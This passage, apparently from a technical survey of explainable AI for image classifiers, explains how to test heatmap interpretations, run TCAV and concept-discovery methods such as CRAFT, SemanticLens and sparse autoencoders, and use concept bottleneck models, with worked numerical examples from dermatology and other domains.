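Cinà and colleagues keep the heatmap and test the reader's interpretation of it. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "dog", and a reader hypothesizes that the reference heatmap, $e_c$, highlights the tail. Call this hypothesis $\theta$. In their first paper, Cinà and colleagues say there is a semantic match if the pictures that fit $\theta$ are exactly those with heatmaps similar to $e_c$.

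The follow-up paper, *Fixing confirmation bias*, turns this into a test. Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence that agrees with what one already believes, such as a heatmap over the liver when a doctor already expects fatty liver. The test needs a collection of pictures $X$ and a distance $d$ between heatmaps. Let $M(f,x,y)$ be the heatmap that method $M$ produces for picture $x$ with label $y$ and classifier $f$. Two heatmaps count as similar if the distance between them is at most $\varepsilon$. This defines two sets of pictures:

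$$X^\varepsilon = \{x \in X : d(M(f,x,y),\, e_c) \le \varepsilon\}$$

$$X^\theta = \{x \in X : (x,y) \text{ satisfies } \theta\}$$

In a perfect match, the sets are the same. Otherwise, two proportions describe how they overlap:

$$q_1 = P(x \in X^\theta \mid x \in X^\varepsilon) \qquad q_2 = P(x \in X^\varepsilon \mid x \in X^\theta)$$

The first is the share of pictures with a similar heatmap that fit the hypothesis, and the second is the share of pictures fitting the hypothesis that have a similar heatmap. They are the precision and recall of using the heatmap to predict whether $\theta$ is true.

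Suppose that out of 1,000 pictures, 100 have a heatmap similar to the reference, 200 show a tail, and 80 do both. Then $q_1$ is 80/100, or 0.8, and $q_2$ is 80/200, or 0.4. The reader can conclude that this kind of heatmap is a fairly good sign of a tail, since 80% of the pictures with it show one, compared with 20% of all the pictures. But she can't conclude that the classifier generally uses a tail when there is one, because 120 of the 200 pictures with tails produced a different heatmap.

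The numbers also don't establish that tails caused the heat. Pictures with a visible tail probably tend to show the animal from the side, so the heatmap may depend on the animal's pose, just as Farhadi and colleagues' "wheel" detector depended on metal. In a revised version of the follow-up paper, Cinà and colleagues state hypotheses more specifically, in the form "if A, then B". For example, if a street scene contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, then at least 80% of the contribution lies on the crossing. This checks where the heat is as well as what the picture contains.

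Both $q_1$ and $q_2$ depend on $\varepsilon$. To avoid choosing a value, a tester can rank all the pictures by how close their heatmaps are to the reference and calculate the AUC, which is the chance that a random picture that fits the hypothesis has a heatmap closer to the reference than a random picture that doesn't. If heatmaps in the tail example could only be similar or dissimilar, and ties counted as half, the AUC would be 0.69.

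A high AUC means that heatmaps separate the two groups of pictures, but the heatmaps within each group may not be very similar. Cinà and colleagues therefore also report the median distance of all the heatmaps from the reference. A small median means that at least half of the heatmaps are much like the reference.

### Experiments with shapes and photographs

In their main image experiment, Cinà and colleagues trained a network on 4,800 artificial pictures of four to nine coloured squares and rectangles, one of them red. The task was to classify the red shape as "big" or "small" compared with the others. The correct answer depended on the areas of the red, largest and smallest shapes. The network classified 91.5% of the test pictures correctly, so one would expect it to rely on the red shape.

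They computed SHAP heatmaps and measured the share of the total contribution that fell on the red shape. The distance between two heatmaps was the difference between their shares. One hypothesis was that at least 10% of the contribution fell on the red shape. Another was that less than 5% did and that the prediction was correct. All four hypotheses had high AUCs, and the median distance was typically about 6 percentage points. A typical heatmap was therefore close even to references that placed less than 5% on the red shape. They concluded that the network gave the red shape little weight in all the pictures, although a median can only support this for at least half of them.

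The high AUCs are less informative than they seem because the hypotheses and the distance both depend on the same share. The useful finding is that this share was so small.

They then added the largest and smallest shapes. Median distances were between about 10% and 20%, and the three shapes together tended to receive less than half of the contribution. Since only these three shapes affect the correct answer, the researchers concluded that the network relied on spurious correlations. It may have, but a sound classifier also has to compare all the shapes to find the largest. SHAP also runs the classifier on versions of the picture with different parts missing. When the largest shape is missing, the second largest takes its place and may change the answer, so SHAP should give the other shapes some of the contribution even if the classifier is perfect.

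The revised version adds 5,307 real photographs, which a network classified as containing a vehicle or not with 87.6% accuracy. The median distance from the reference heatmap was about 0.45, both when the reference placed at least 90% of the contribution inside the box around the object and when it placed less than 10% there. A typical heatmap therefore placed roughly half of the contribution inside the box. Cinà and colleagues take this as evidence that the network focused on the objects and that context played no role. But roughly half of the contribution lay outside the box, and if a bus fills half of a photograph, heat spread at random would also put about half of it on the bus.

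An experiment on text gives clearer support because it identified a bias that the researchers had deliberately created. They trained one language model only on passages that answered a question in the first sentence, and another on passages with the answers spread throughout. The biased model's explanations consistently gave the first sentence about half of the contribution, even when the answer was elsewhere. The other model's explanations did so mainly when the answer was in the first sentence.

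### Is the problem specific to images?

In the preprint of their first paper, Cinà and colleagues claim that critics of these explanations are generalising a problem "specific to image data", which they changed to "unstructured data such as images" in the published version. Their argument depends on the distinction between low-level and high-level features. If a program lists blood pressure as the largest contributor to a patient's risk score, a doctor knows exactly what contributed and can disagree, perhaps because she knows a drug has raised it. She can't do the same with a heatmap, because it doesn't show which pattern of pixels the classifier responded to.

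The argument succeeds for single entries in a table, but a model of patient records can also respond to combinations of entries, and Cinà and colleagues accept that tables are then no better than images. In one of their experiments, they invented a table in which a high value of one variable made the outcome more likely when a second variable was 1 and less likely when it was 0. They could not tell from the first variable's contribution alone that the model had learned this, so they had to test it as a hypothesis. They also place text and time series between tables and images, since a word or a single measurement has some meaning on its own but also depends on its context.

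Some image classifiers avoid the problem, too. If a program measured a mole's asymmetry and diameter and gave only those numbers to a classifier, a report that diameter contributed most would be as clear as the one about blood pressure. The problem arises whenever a model works with patterns that nobody has named, and raw images are the extreme case because they contain only such patterns.

### What the test requires

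Someone has to decide which pictures fit the hypothesis. This was easy for the artificial shapes, whose positions and sizes came with the pictures, and for the photographs, which already had boxes around the objects. The HAM10000 skin images have no labels for irregular borders, so a dermatologist who suspected that a heatmap highlighted such borders would first have to find people to label them. Dermatologists might then disagree about which borders are irregular.

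The choice of $\varepsilon$ can change the conclusion. In the experiment with the artificial table, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered $q_1$ from 1.0 to 0.66 and raised $q_2$ from 0.025 to 0.42. A tester who reported only $q_1$ at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ could claim a perfect match, although nearly all the cases that fitted the hypothesis had a different explanation. The AUC doesn't require choosing $\varepsilon$, but it still depends on the distance. In the same experiment, the median distance fell from 0.20 to 0.09 when the researchers left out a variable unrelated to the hypothesis.

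The test also assumes that the heatmap is faithful, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge. Guided Backpropagation heatmaps, for example, can trace the stripes of any striped animal, so the hypothesis "this heatmap shows stripes" might have high values of $q_1$ and $q_2$ even if the network had random weights. The reader would then understand the heatmap correctly but learn nothing about the classifier. A tester should therefore check faithfulness first, by randomising the weights and by changing the picture to see if the prediction changes.

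Even with a faithful heatmap, the test can only be used to check hypotheses that somebody proposes. A radiologist who didn't know the model could use sharpness as a shortcut would check whether the heatmap highlighted cloudy areas of the lungs. She might find a good match even if the model was relying on sharpness, because sharpness and cloudiness could well vary together.

### Recent replacements for heatmaps

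*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides many pictures of a class into named parts and adds up the heat on each part, so a reader can see which parts matter for the class in general without looking through every heatmap. But these totals don't show whether a dog's ears, for instance, matter because of their shape or their colour.

Pazzani and colleagues trained a network to predict features such as a wing bar along with the species, then used Grad-CAM to locate each feature, so the explanation names the feature and shows where it is. But a network trained this way can predict the wing bar and the species separately, so it may not have used the wing bar to identify the species. *LLEXICORP* (2025) also combines concepts with heatmaps. In its evaluation, only 61% of responses agreed that the highlighted areas showed where the concept was,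 which suggests that naming a concept can make a vague location more noticeable.

*SketchXplain* replaces the heatmap with a line drawing. Its classifier first scores named concepts and then computes the label from those scores. For each concept, the program makes a Grad-CAM heatmap, and it combines these maps according to how much each concept matters for the label. It then extracts fine lines from the photograph, such as the wrinkles in a face, and favours those in the highlighted areas. Finally, it adjusts the strokes of the sketch to reduce

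$$L = -\cos(z_s, z_x) - \lambda_t \cos(z_s, z_y) + \lambda_\kappa \kappa$$

Here $z_s$, $z_x$ and $z_y$ are feature vectors for the sketch, the photograph and the predicted label. They come from CLIP, a separate network that turns pictures and text into vectors that can be compared. The cosine is higher the more similar two vectors are, $\kappa$ measures how curved the strokes are, and the two values of $\lambda$ weight the second and third terms. The program therefore favours smooth strokes that make the sketch resemble both the photograph and the label.

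The paper reports that people interpreted these sketches faster than heatmaps. A sketch can show a ragged edge instead of only highlighting the area around it, as a heatmap does. However, the paper describes the sketches as rationalisations that draw on more than the original prediction model. This is a particular concern for verification because the second term of the formula uses the predicted label, whether or not it is right. If the classifier labels a melanoma benign, the program will favour strokes that make the sketch look more like a benign mole.

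## Finding named concepts inside a trained model

Concept methods try to name the property that a heatmap doesn't identify. They find a pattern in the network's features, give it a name such as "ragged border", and estimate how much the pattern affects the predictions. These methods work on a classifier that is already trained, unlike concept bottleneck models, which developers train to compute labels from named concepts.

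The pattern can span several units. One of the invented lesion classifiers stored border irregularity and evenness of colour only as their sum, 2.5, and their difference, 1.5. Adding these two numbers and halving the result gives the border irregularity, 2.0. Researchers call such a weighted combination of units a direction, because it corresponds to a direction in a space with one axis per unit.

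### How TCAV tests a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether a lesion classifier uses ragged borders, a dermatologist takes four steps:

1. She collects pictures that show ragged borders and a set of random pictures for comparison. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, put the number of examples at 50 to 150 per concept.
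2. She runs both sets through the network, records the values in one layer, and fits a linear boundary between the two sets. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures, is the concept activation vector, $v_C$.
3. For each picture $x$ of class $k$, she computes how fast the class's sum would rise if the layer's values moved slightly in that direction. If $f(x)$ stands for the layer's values and $h_k$ for the rest of the network's calculation, this directional derivative is

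$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

4. She counts the share of the class's pictures, $X_k$, for which the result is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose the layer has only two units. The pictures of ragged borders cluster around (5, 4) and the random pictures around (1, 1), with the same spread in every direction. The difference between the two centres is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length of 5 gives a $v_C$ of (0.8, 0.6). The dermatologist then tests five photographs of melanomas.

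| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.80 + 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.40 − 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.16 + 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 4 | (−0.3, 0.6) | −0.24 + 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 5 | (−2.0, −1.0) | −1.60 − 0.60 | −2.20 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many random sets and discard the concept if its scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

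They also checked the method on networks whose use of captions they could measure separately. They wrote captions such as "zebra" on photographs, some of them wrong, and trained networks on the results. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. The TCAV scores largely agreed with this test. They also examined a network that grades eye damage from diabetes. Haemorrhages and small aneurysms, which doctors associate with moderate disease, had a high TCAV score for mild disease. This was consistent with the network often grading mild cases as moderate.

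### What a score of 0.8 means

A score of 0.8 means that a small step in the concept's direction would raise the melanoma sum for 80% of the melanoma photographs tested. It doesn't mean that ragged borders account for 80% of the prediction, or that 80% of the photographs show them. The score doesn't measure the size of the effect. In the example, the five values average −0.13 because the fall for the fifth photograph outweighs the four rises. Since the score describes a whole class, a doctor can't use it to tell whether her patient's lesion is like the first photograph or the fifth.

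A concept can have a TCAV score of 1 and still have no effect on the prediction. In the original lesion classifier, features 1 and 2 had weights of 1.2 and −0.4 for melanoma and 0.1 and 0.8 for benign mole. Suppose a step in the concept's direction raises feature 1 by 1.2 and feature 2 by 1.1. The melanoma sum then rises by 1.44 − 0.44, or 1.0, and the benign sum by 0.12 + 0.88, which is also 1.0. The difference between the sums stays the same, and so does the classifier's final score. The concept would still get a TCAV score of 1 for melanoma because TCAV measures one class at a time. A user who also tested it for benign moles would get a score of 1 again, and would have reason to doubt the melanoma result.

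This example uses the last layer, where TCAV is least informative. Only a weighted sum follows that layer, so the gradient is the same for every picture and the score can only be 0 or 1. In earlier layers the gradient varies from picture to picture, but it measures only the effect of a small change. A large change, such as replacing a smooth border with a very ragged one, could have a different effect.

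### Finding patterns without prepared examples

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thinks of. With discovery methods, a program first finds recurring patterns in the network's features, and people then name them.

Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) proposed one of the first methods for finding concepts automatically, Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE). ACE cuts pictures of one class into segments, runs each one through the network, groups segments that produce similar values, and tests each group with TCAV. A user then looks at the segments in a group, which might all be wheels, and decides what they have in common. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, object that ACE has to enlarge each segment and fill in the space around it, which distorts what the network computes. ACE also discards segments that fit no group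 well, without measuring how much information this loses.

CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses square crops, so there is nothing to fill in, though it still enlarges them. It puts the network's values for all the crops into a table $A$, with one row per crop, and approximates it by the product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

$$A \approx UW$$

Each row of $W$ is a direction, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every direction in one crop. Because the amounts can't be negative, the directions add up and never cancel out, which tends to make them easier to name. CRAFT then estimates which directions matter by varying the amounts and recording how the prediction changes.

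A list of discovered concepts may leave out much of what the network uses. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore measure completeness, the extent to which the concepts account for the weights that produce a class's score. In the example that illustrates their method, completeness is 0.66, so by this measure the listed concepts don't account for about a third of the basis for the class.

Concept relevance propagation (Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) starts from a single prediction and divides the class's score among the units of the last layer according to their contributions. It then divides each unit's share among the units of the layer before, and so on back to the pixels. This produces a separate heatmap for each unit. In the Grad-CAM example, these heatmaps would show which corner's heat came from feature 1 and which from feature 3. To guess what a feature responds to, a user could then look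 at other pictures in which it contributed strongly.

A network can also represent more patterns than it has units. Two units can store three findings that rarely occur together if each finding has its own direction, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each unit then takes part in two or three findings, so neither has a clear meaning alone. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this. It turns the layer's values $a$ into a much longer list $z$, then reconstructs the original values from that list:

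$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e) \qquad \hat{a} = W_d z + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. If $W_e$ contains the three directions above and $b_e$ is zero, the values (−0.5, 0.87) become (0, 1, 0), so the second finding has its own entry.

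Researchers first used sparse autoencoders widely on language models, and in 2025 several groups applied them to vision models. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al.) found that the entries of $z$ were much more likely than the original units to respond to one kind of thing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens et al.) changed individual entries and observed the effect on the model's output, which tests whether the model uses a pattern as well as containing it. But *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al.) reported that autoencoders trained on similar data for the same model could produce very different lists of patterns. An expert who relied on one list might therefore be checking concepts that a second run would not have found. The paper also proposed a more stable version that builds each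 direction from averages of real data.

### Names from crowd workers

Concept discovery methods such as ACE produce groups of pictures that somebody has to name, and people may disagree about what a group shows. When Balayn and colleagues ran ACE on a classifier for sharks, lobsters and tench (a freshwater fish), one group contained grey water, a grey shark fin and a grey shark stomach. The concept could have been "grey" or "part of a shark".

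Their own method, developed at Delft University of Technology, relies on crowd workers to name the concepts. A program computes a heatmap for each picture. Three workers draw boxes around the things in the highlighted areas and describe each with a noun and adjectives, such as "cross" and "red". After correcting the spelling and merging similar words, the program makes a table of which concepts occur in which pictures. It then measures each concept's association with the predicted label using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. If workers marked a cross in 90 of 150 pictures labelled "ambulance" and 10 of 150 labelled "van", V would be 0.57. Users can also ask about combinations, such as a cross and a flashing light without blue sky.

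To test the method, the researchers stamped dates on photographs of pedestrians and added the time only to those of one sex. A network trained to recognise sex could then use the time to tell the two apart. "Hour" and "minute" ranked highest, with a V of 0.93. However, the researchers had named the highlighted areas themselves, so the result is good evidence for the statistics but not for the crowd's names.

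The researchers compared crowd workers' labels for the fish pictures with their own. Only 48% of the crowd's concepts at the finest level of detail matched one of the researchers' concepts, and the crowd found 61% of the researchers' concepts. Much of the mismatch was in the wording. Where the researchers had written "shellfish" and "sauce", workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid". Some workers were more precise than the researchers and distinguished a shark's caudal fin from its dorsal fin. The program that merged similar words also made mistakes, such as grouping a lobster's antenna with network equipment.

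Workers can name only what is in the highlighted area, and the network may not have used what they name. In one test with stamped photographs, "coat" had a statistically significant association with the label because coats often appeared next to the writing. Its V was only 0.19, and Balayn and colleagues suggest being suspicious of values below 0.2. That cutoff would not rule out an object that always appeared with the real cue.

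### Names from a class hierarchy or an ontology

Concept induction uses logic to find names for concepts. *Towards Human-Compatible XAI* (Widmer, Sarker and colleagues, 2022) uses a hierarchy of about 1.9 million categories from Wikipedia, in which an oven, for instance, might fall under kitchen appliances. Given one set of pictures with object tags and another set for contrast, the program searches for categories that apply to as many pictures in the first set and as few in the second as possible. A researcher could name a unit in a network by supplying pictures that activate it as the first set and pictures that don't as the second.

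In their first experiment, 296 crowd workers saw pairs of picture sets, such as eight bedrooms and eight parks. They chose which of two lists of up to seven concepts better described how the first set differed from the second. The lists came from people, from the program, or from the program after the researchers had shuffled the pictures between the sets. Workers preferred the human list to the program's 87% of the time, and preferred the program's list to the shuffled one equally often. Results varied across the 45 pairs. For poolrooms and driveways, 75 of 98 workers preferred the program's list to the human one, but for valleys and yards, 74 of 98 preferred the shuffled list to the program's.

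The second experiment asked 100 workers to match lists of concepts to groups of pictures that a classifier had labelled correctly or incorrectly. For example, offices that it had mistaken for kitchens might contain microwave ovens. The researchers first removed the program's more abstract concepts, because people tended to name concrete objects. They measured performance by $d'$, which is 0 for guessing and rises as people distinguish the groups better. Depending on the groups compared, $d'$ was between 1.68 and 2.06 for the program's lists and between 3.05 and 15.31 for the human lists. For someone with no preference for either answer, a $d'$ of 2 corresponds to 84% correct, so the program's lists were clearly useful.

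Neither experiment looked inside an image network. The first used an imaginary classifier, and the second used one that worked from object tags instead of pixels. The results show that people can understand names from a hierarchy when somebody has already identified the objects. Naming a network's units is harder, because a unit may respond to something that nobody has tagged.

An ontology is a structured description of a subject, including how its terms relate. Amara, Samuel and König-Ries (2024) built one for tomato diseases in *Integrating domain knowledge for enhanced concept model explainability in Plant Disease classification*, so that users of TCAV wouldn't need to know which symptoms to test. The ontology links each disease to colours, leaf shapes and symptoms. Bacterial spot, for instance, is linked to leaf spots and the colour brown. A program looks up a disease's concepts, generates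 pictures of them, such as different shades of brown, and gives the pictures to TCAV.

The names are therefore ones that plant scientists use, and nobody has to collect examples by hand. But plain brown pictures define a direction for brown in general, which may include brown soil as well as brown spots. A network could get a high score either by recognising the spots or by learning what the ground looked like in the photographs of diseased leaves. An ontology of symptoms also has no entry for soil, so this method would not lead a user to test it.

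### Names from a vision-language model

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate the naming. For each unit, their program collects the pictures that activate it most (30 were enough in their ImageNet tests) and crops them to the relevant part with concept relevance propagation. It then uses CLIP or a similar vision-language model to compute the average vector of the crops, $\vartheta$. The score for a possible name with text vector $t$ is

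$$s = \cos(t, \vartheta) - \cos(t_0, \vartheta)$$

where $t_0$ is the vector for an empty description. The unit gets the name with the highest score, or no name if every score is too low. Concept relevance propagation also estimates how much the unit contributed to each prediction.

They applied this to a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet and looked for the concepts behind the label "ox". The network used units for horns and short, rough fur, but also units for carts, palm trees and Indian people, who often appear in photographs of oxen at work. The researchers then generated pictures that had carts, palm trees or Indian people but no ox. One of the three was rarely enough to mislead the network, but when a picture combined them all, "ox" was among the network's top five labels more than half the time. This is stronger evidence than the units' names alone, because it shows that the named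 concepts can affect the prediction. In each of the 26 other classes the researchers examined, the network also relied on irrelevant or background features, such as snow for "shovel".

Their medical example was a network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. They listed concepts based on the ABCDE rule, such as "asymmetric lesion" and "ragged border", and misleading ones such as hairs, rulers and plasters. For evolution, the E in the rule, they used "crusty surface". The names came from a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.

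Some units matched findings that dermatologists use, including irregular streaks and a blue-white veil. Others matched a measuring scale, a blue plaster and red skin. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to the label "other", while rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma". A plaster next to a melanoma might therefore lower the model's score for melanoma.

Dreyer and colleagues removed the 40 of 512 units in the second-to-last layer whose names indicated such artefacts, and separately retrained the network on pictures with artefacts pasted in at random. Both changes raised accuracy on pictures without artefacts, most of all for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. The researchers then added rulers, plasters or a red tint to test pictures. Retraining had made the network much less sensitive to these artefacts, but removing the units had helped only a little. With a red tint,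 the network without those units still lost more than 20% of its accuracy on lesions that were not melanoma.

Removing the 40 units would have solved the problem if no other units had responded to artefacts, so the network evidently also stored this information in units with other names or none. The audit had found that red skin counted towards "other", so a red tint should have made that label more likely for these lesions, but it made it less likely. Perhaps this happened because the tint also coloured the lesion itself. The researchers could not predict from the name "red skin" how the network would react to redness.

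### How a name can mislead

A direction may combine several properties. If the pictures of ragged borders that a dermatologist collects for TCAV also show larger and darker moles than the random pictures, the boundary between the two sets will depend partly on size and colour. Farhadi and colleagues had the same problem with their "wheel" detector. A better comparison set would contain smooth-bordered moles of similar size and colour. Dreyer and colleagues found that some single units in VGG-16 also had several unrelated roles, and that the units of vision transformers, a newer type of network, were generally harder to interpret than those of ResNets.

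To find mixed units, they split each unit's crops into two groups and measured how different the groups were in CLIP's space. In studies with more than 218 crowd workers, this and their other measures of interpretability had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements. But the measures and the judgements were both based on whether the crops looked alike. Szegedy and colleagues found that images that strongly activate random mixtures of units also look alike, so the correlations are only weak evidence that a unit's name describes what it computes.

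A network can also contain a concept without using it. A chest X-ray classifier can learn a direction for a patient's sex simply because sex affects body shape. A linear boundary could then separate men from women almost perfectly, even if the direction had no effect on the diagnosis. Names from CLIP or a class hierarchy have the same limitation because they describe only the pictures that activate a unit. Users need a separate measure of the unit's effect on the output, preferably a test like the one with palm trees and carts.

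Someone who names a unit from the 30 images that activate it most strongly sees only a small part of its behaviour. Those images may all show one thing, while something else causes the weaker activations, which are much more common. Dreyer and colleagues describe a unit in one ResNet that responds to a mop-like texture and helps to identify both mops and Komondors, dogs with long white cords of hair. If its strongest images happened to show only dogs, someone would reasonably call it "dog hair" and be puzzled when it contributed to a prediction of "mop". In another network, a unit named "long fur" depended on an earlier unit for grass and responded to long-haired animals on grass, which nobody could have known from the name.

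Testing for a semantic match over many pictures would reveal some of these mistakes. But a program can only choose from the names on its list, which may not include the right one. The researchers identified palm trees, Indian people and watermarks as cues for "ox" by looking at units that had matched none of the listed names.

### Can people tell a generalisation from a mistake?

Some methods show users a set of similar picture fragments without naming the concept, so users must work it out themselves. The fragments may differ from the picture being explained because the network has misrepresented it, or because the network has correctly ignored an unimportant detail. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people can tell these two cases apart.

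Thirty-three people, not chosen for railway experience, judged an AI that supposedly classified photographs of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. The AI did not exist, and Müller had assembled all the explanations by hand. For each of 60 photographs, participants saw the label, a heatmap over the person, and five fragments of other photographs that supposedly showed the concept the AI had detected. They rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100 and gave the concept a short name.

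Müller assumed that danger depended most on a person's position relative to the tracks and less on what the person was doing. She varied the two separately. The examples in the table are for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks.

| Type of explanation | What the five fragments show | Average rating | Names that mentioned the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 | 55.6% |
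| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 | 36.8% |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 | 35.1% |
| Wrong relation | People walking in various places | 39.9 | 37.1% |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 | 30.9% |

She had expected generalisations to do as well as precise matches and better than wrong actions. Instead, participants rated them significantly lower than precise matches, with no significant difference from wrong actions. Participants did notice when the position was wrong, and rated those explanations much lower. Ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the label. Precise explanations averaged 90.8 when participants agreed that a scene was dangerous, but 40.7 when they thought a scene labelled "dangerous" was safe.

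One possible reason is that participants overlooked the actions, since most of their names for generalisations didn't mention any. But some complained that the fragments were too varied, and nobody complained that they were too similar. Participants may have thought the AI's task was to find the closest matches, and the instructions didn't explain that variation could be a good sign. Train drivers might also have responded differently, because they pay attention to what people near the tracks are doing.

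The ratings measure how good the AI seemed, so they don't show whether participants could have identified a generalisation if Müller had asked them to. Treating the two kinds of explanation alike also isn't clearly a mistake if the action makes no difference to the danger. But the difference matters to someone verifying a classifier, because a network that has learned "standing on tracks" may not react to a child sitting there, while one that recognises "being on tracks" should.

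Müller suggests that adding a phrase such as "being on tracks" could help people see what varied fragments have in common. But someone would have to choose the phrase, and five fragments showing adults on tracks in daylight would fit "adults on tracks" just as well.

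## Models that state their reasons

Some programs give a reason along with the label, such as "melanoma, because the border is ragged". How much a dermatologist can learn from the reason depends on how the program produced it. One kind of program first scores a list of named concepts and then computes the label from those scores alone, so a different score for the border could have led to a different label. Another kind produces the label and the reason in parallel from the same picture, so the reason may describe the lesion accurately without having influenced the label.

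Editing a model's stated reason shows whether its label depends on that reason. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) that if a network predicts concepts alongside the label, changing its concept predictions does not change the label.

### Computing the label from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, $g$, turns a picture $x$ into one score per concept, and the second, $f$, turns the scores into a label:

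$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

Since $f$ never receives the picture, its only information about the lesion comes from the concept scores. Lampert and colleagues' animal recogniser worked in much the same way, but ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate than such programs. Koh and colleagues revived the design by building it into a deep network. They gave one layer one unit per concept and trained each unit to match people's labels for its concept. The training pictures therefore need concept labels as well as a class label, but new pictures need neither.

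They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent: $g$ learns to predict the concepts from pictures, and $f$ learns to predict the label from people's concept labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- Sequential: $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ produces, mistakes included.
- Joint: both parts learn together, and training reduces

$$\sum_i \left[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \right]$$

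Here $L_Y$ is the error in the label of picture $i$, $L_C$ is the error in its score for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the result is an ordinary classifier with concept names attached to its middle layer. *Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022) uses independent training for a similar design, in which a logistic regression computes the label from the parts of an object.

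Koh and colleagues tested the three versions on knee X-rays and bird photographs. For the X-rays, the model had to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. For the birds, it had to choose among 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

| | Knee X-rays: typical error in the grade | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
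| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concept layer, so for the last column the researchers searched its features for the attributes after training, as TCAV does. They found the attributes much less reliably than in the models trained to predict them.

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and one version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. This is probably the most favourable case, because radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade. The bottleneck made the model somewhat less accurate at identifying bird species, which are not defined by the 112 attributes the model used.

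The joint model also gave some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, then swapped the backgrounds for the test pictures. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of the test pictures, and the joint model in 48.2%. Several species share a wing colour, so each colour appeared against several backgrounds in training, which made the model less likely to associate a colour with a background. But errors in the attributes also roughly doubled, which suggests that the concept scores still depended partly on the background.

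### Correcting a concept

An expert who disagrees with a concept score can replace it and have $f$ recompute the label. Suppose a melanoma classifier scores three of the ABCDE findings between 0 and 1, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results to a constant of −4. It converts the sum $s$ into a probability of melanoma, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. For one photograph, it gives border irregularity a score of 0.9. The dermatologist sees that the edge of the mole is smooth but has a hair lying across it, so she changes the score to 0.

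| | Weight | Score | Product | Corrected score | Corrected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Irregular border | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven colour | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Constant | | | −4.0 | | −4.0 |
| Sum | | | 1.2 | | −2.4 |
| Probability of melanoma | | | 0.77 | | 0.08 |

The correction improves the prediction and shows her that the classifier would not have predicted melanoma if it had not misclassified the border as ragged. She could not have learned that from a heatmap highlighting the edge of the mole.

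The hair may also have made the mole look lopsided, which would make the asymmetry score wrong too. An ordinary concept bottleneck model leaves that score at 0.2 until she corrects it herself. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that represent the correlations between concepts with a multivariate normal distribution. In such a model, correcting the border score can also lower the asymmetry score. This saves work when both scores are wrong for the same reason, but it could introduce a mistake if the mole has a smooth border and really is asymmetrical.

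To measure the benefit of corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the values recorded in their data. Correcting just two of the ten X-ray findings reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No doctor took part, so the experiment shows what perfect corrections would achieve. The bird results give an even more favourable estimate, because the researchers had given every bird of a species the attributes that most of its species had. A "corrected" wing colour therefore described the typical member of the right species, even if the bird in the photograph looked different.

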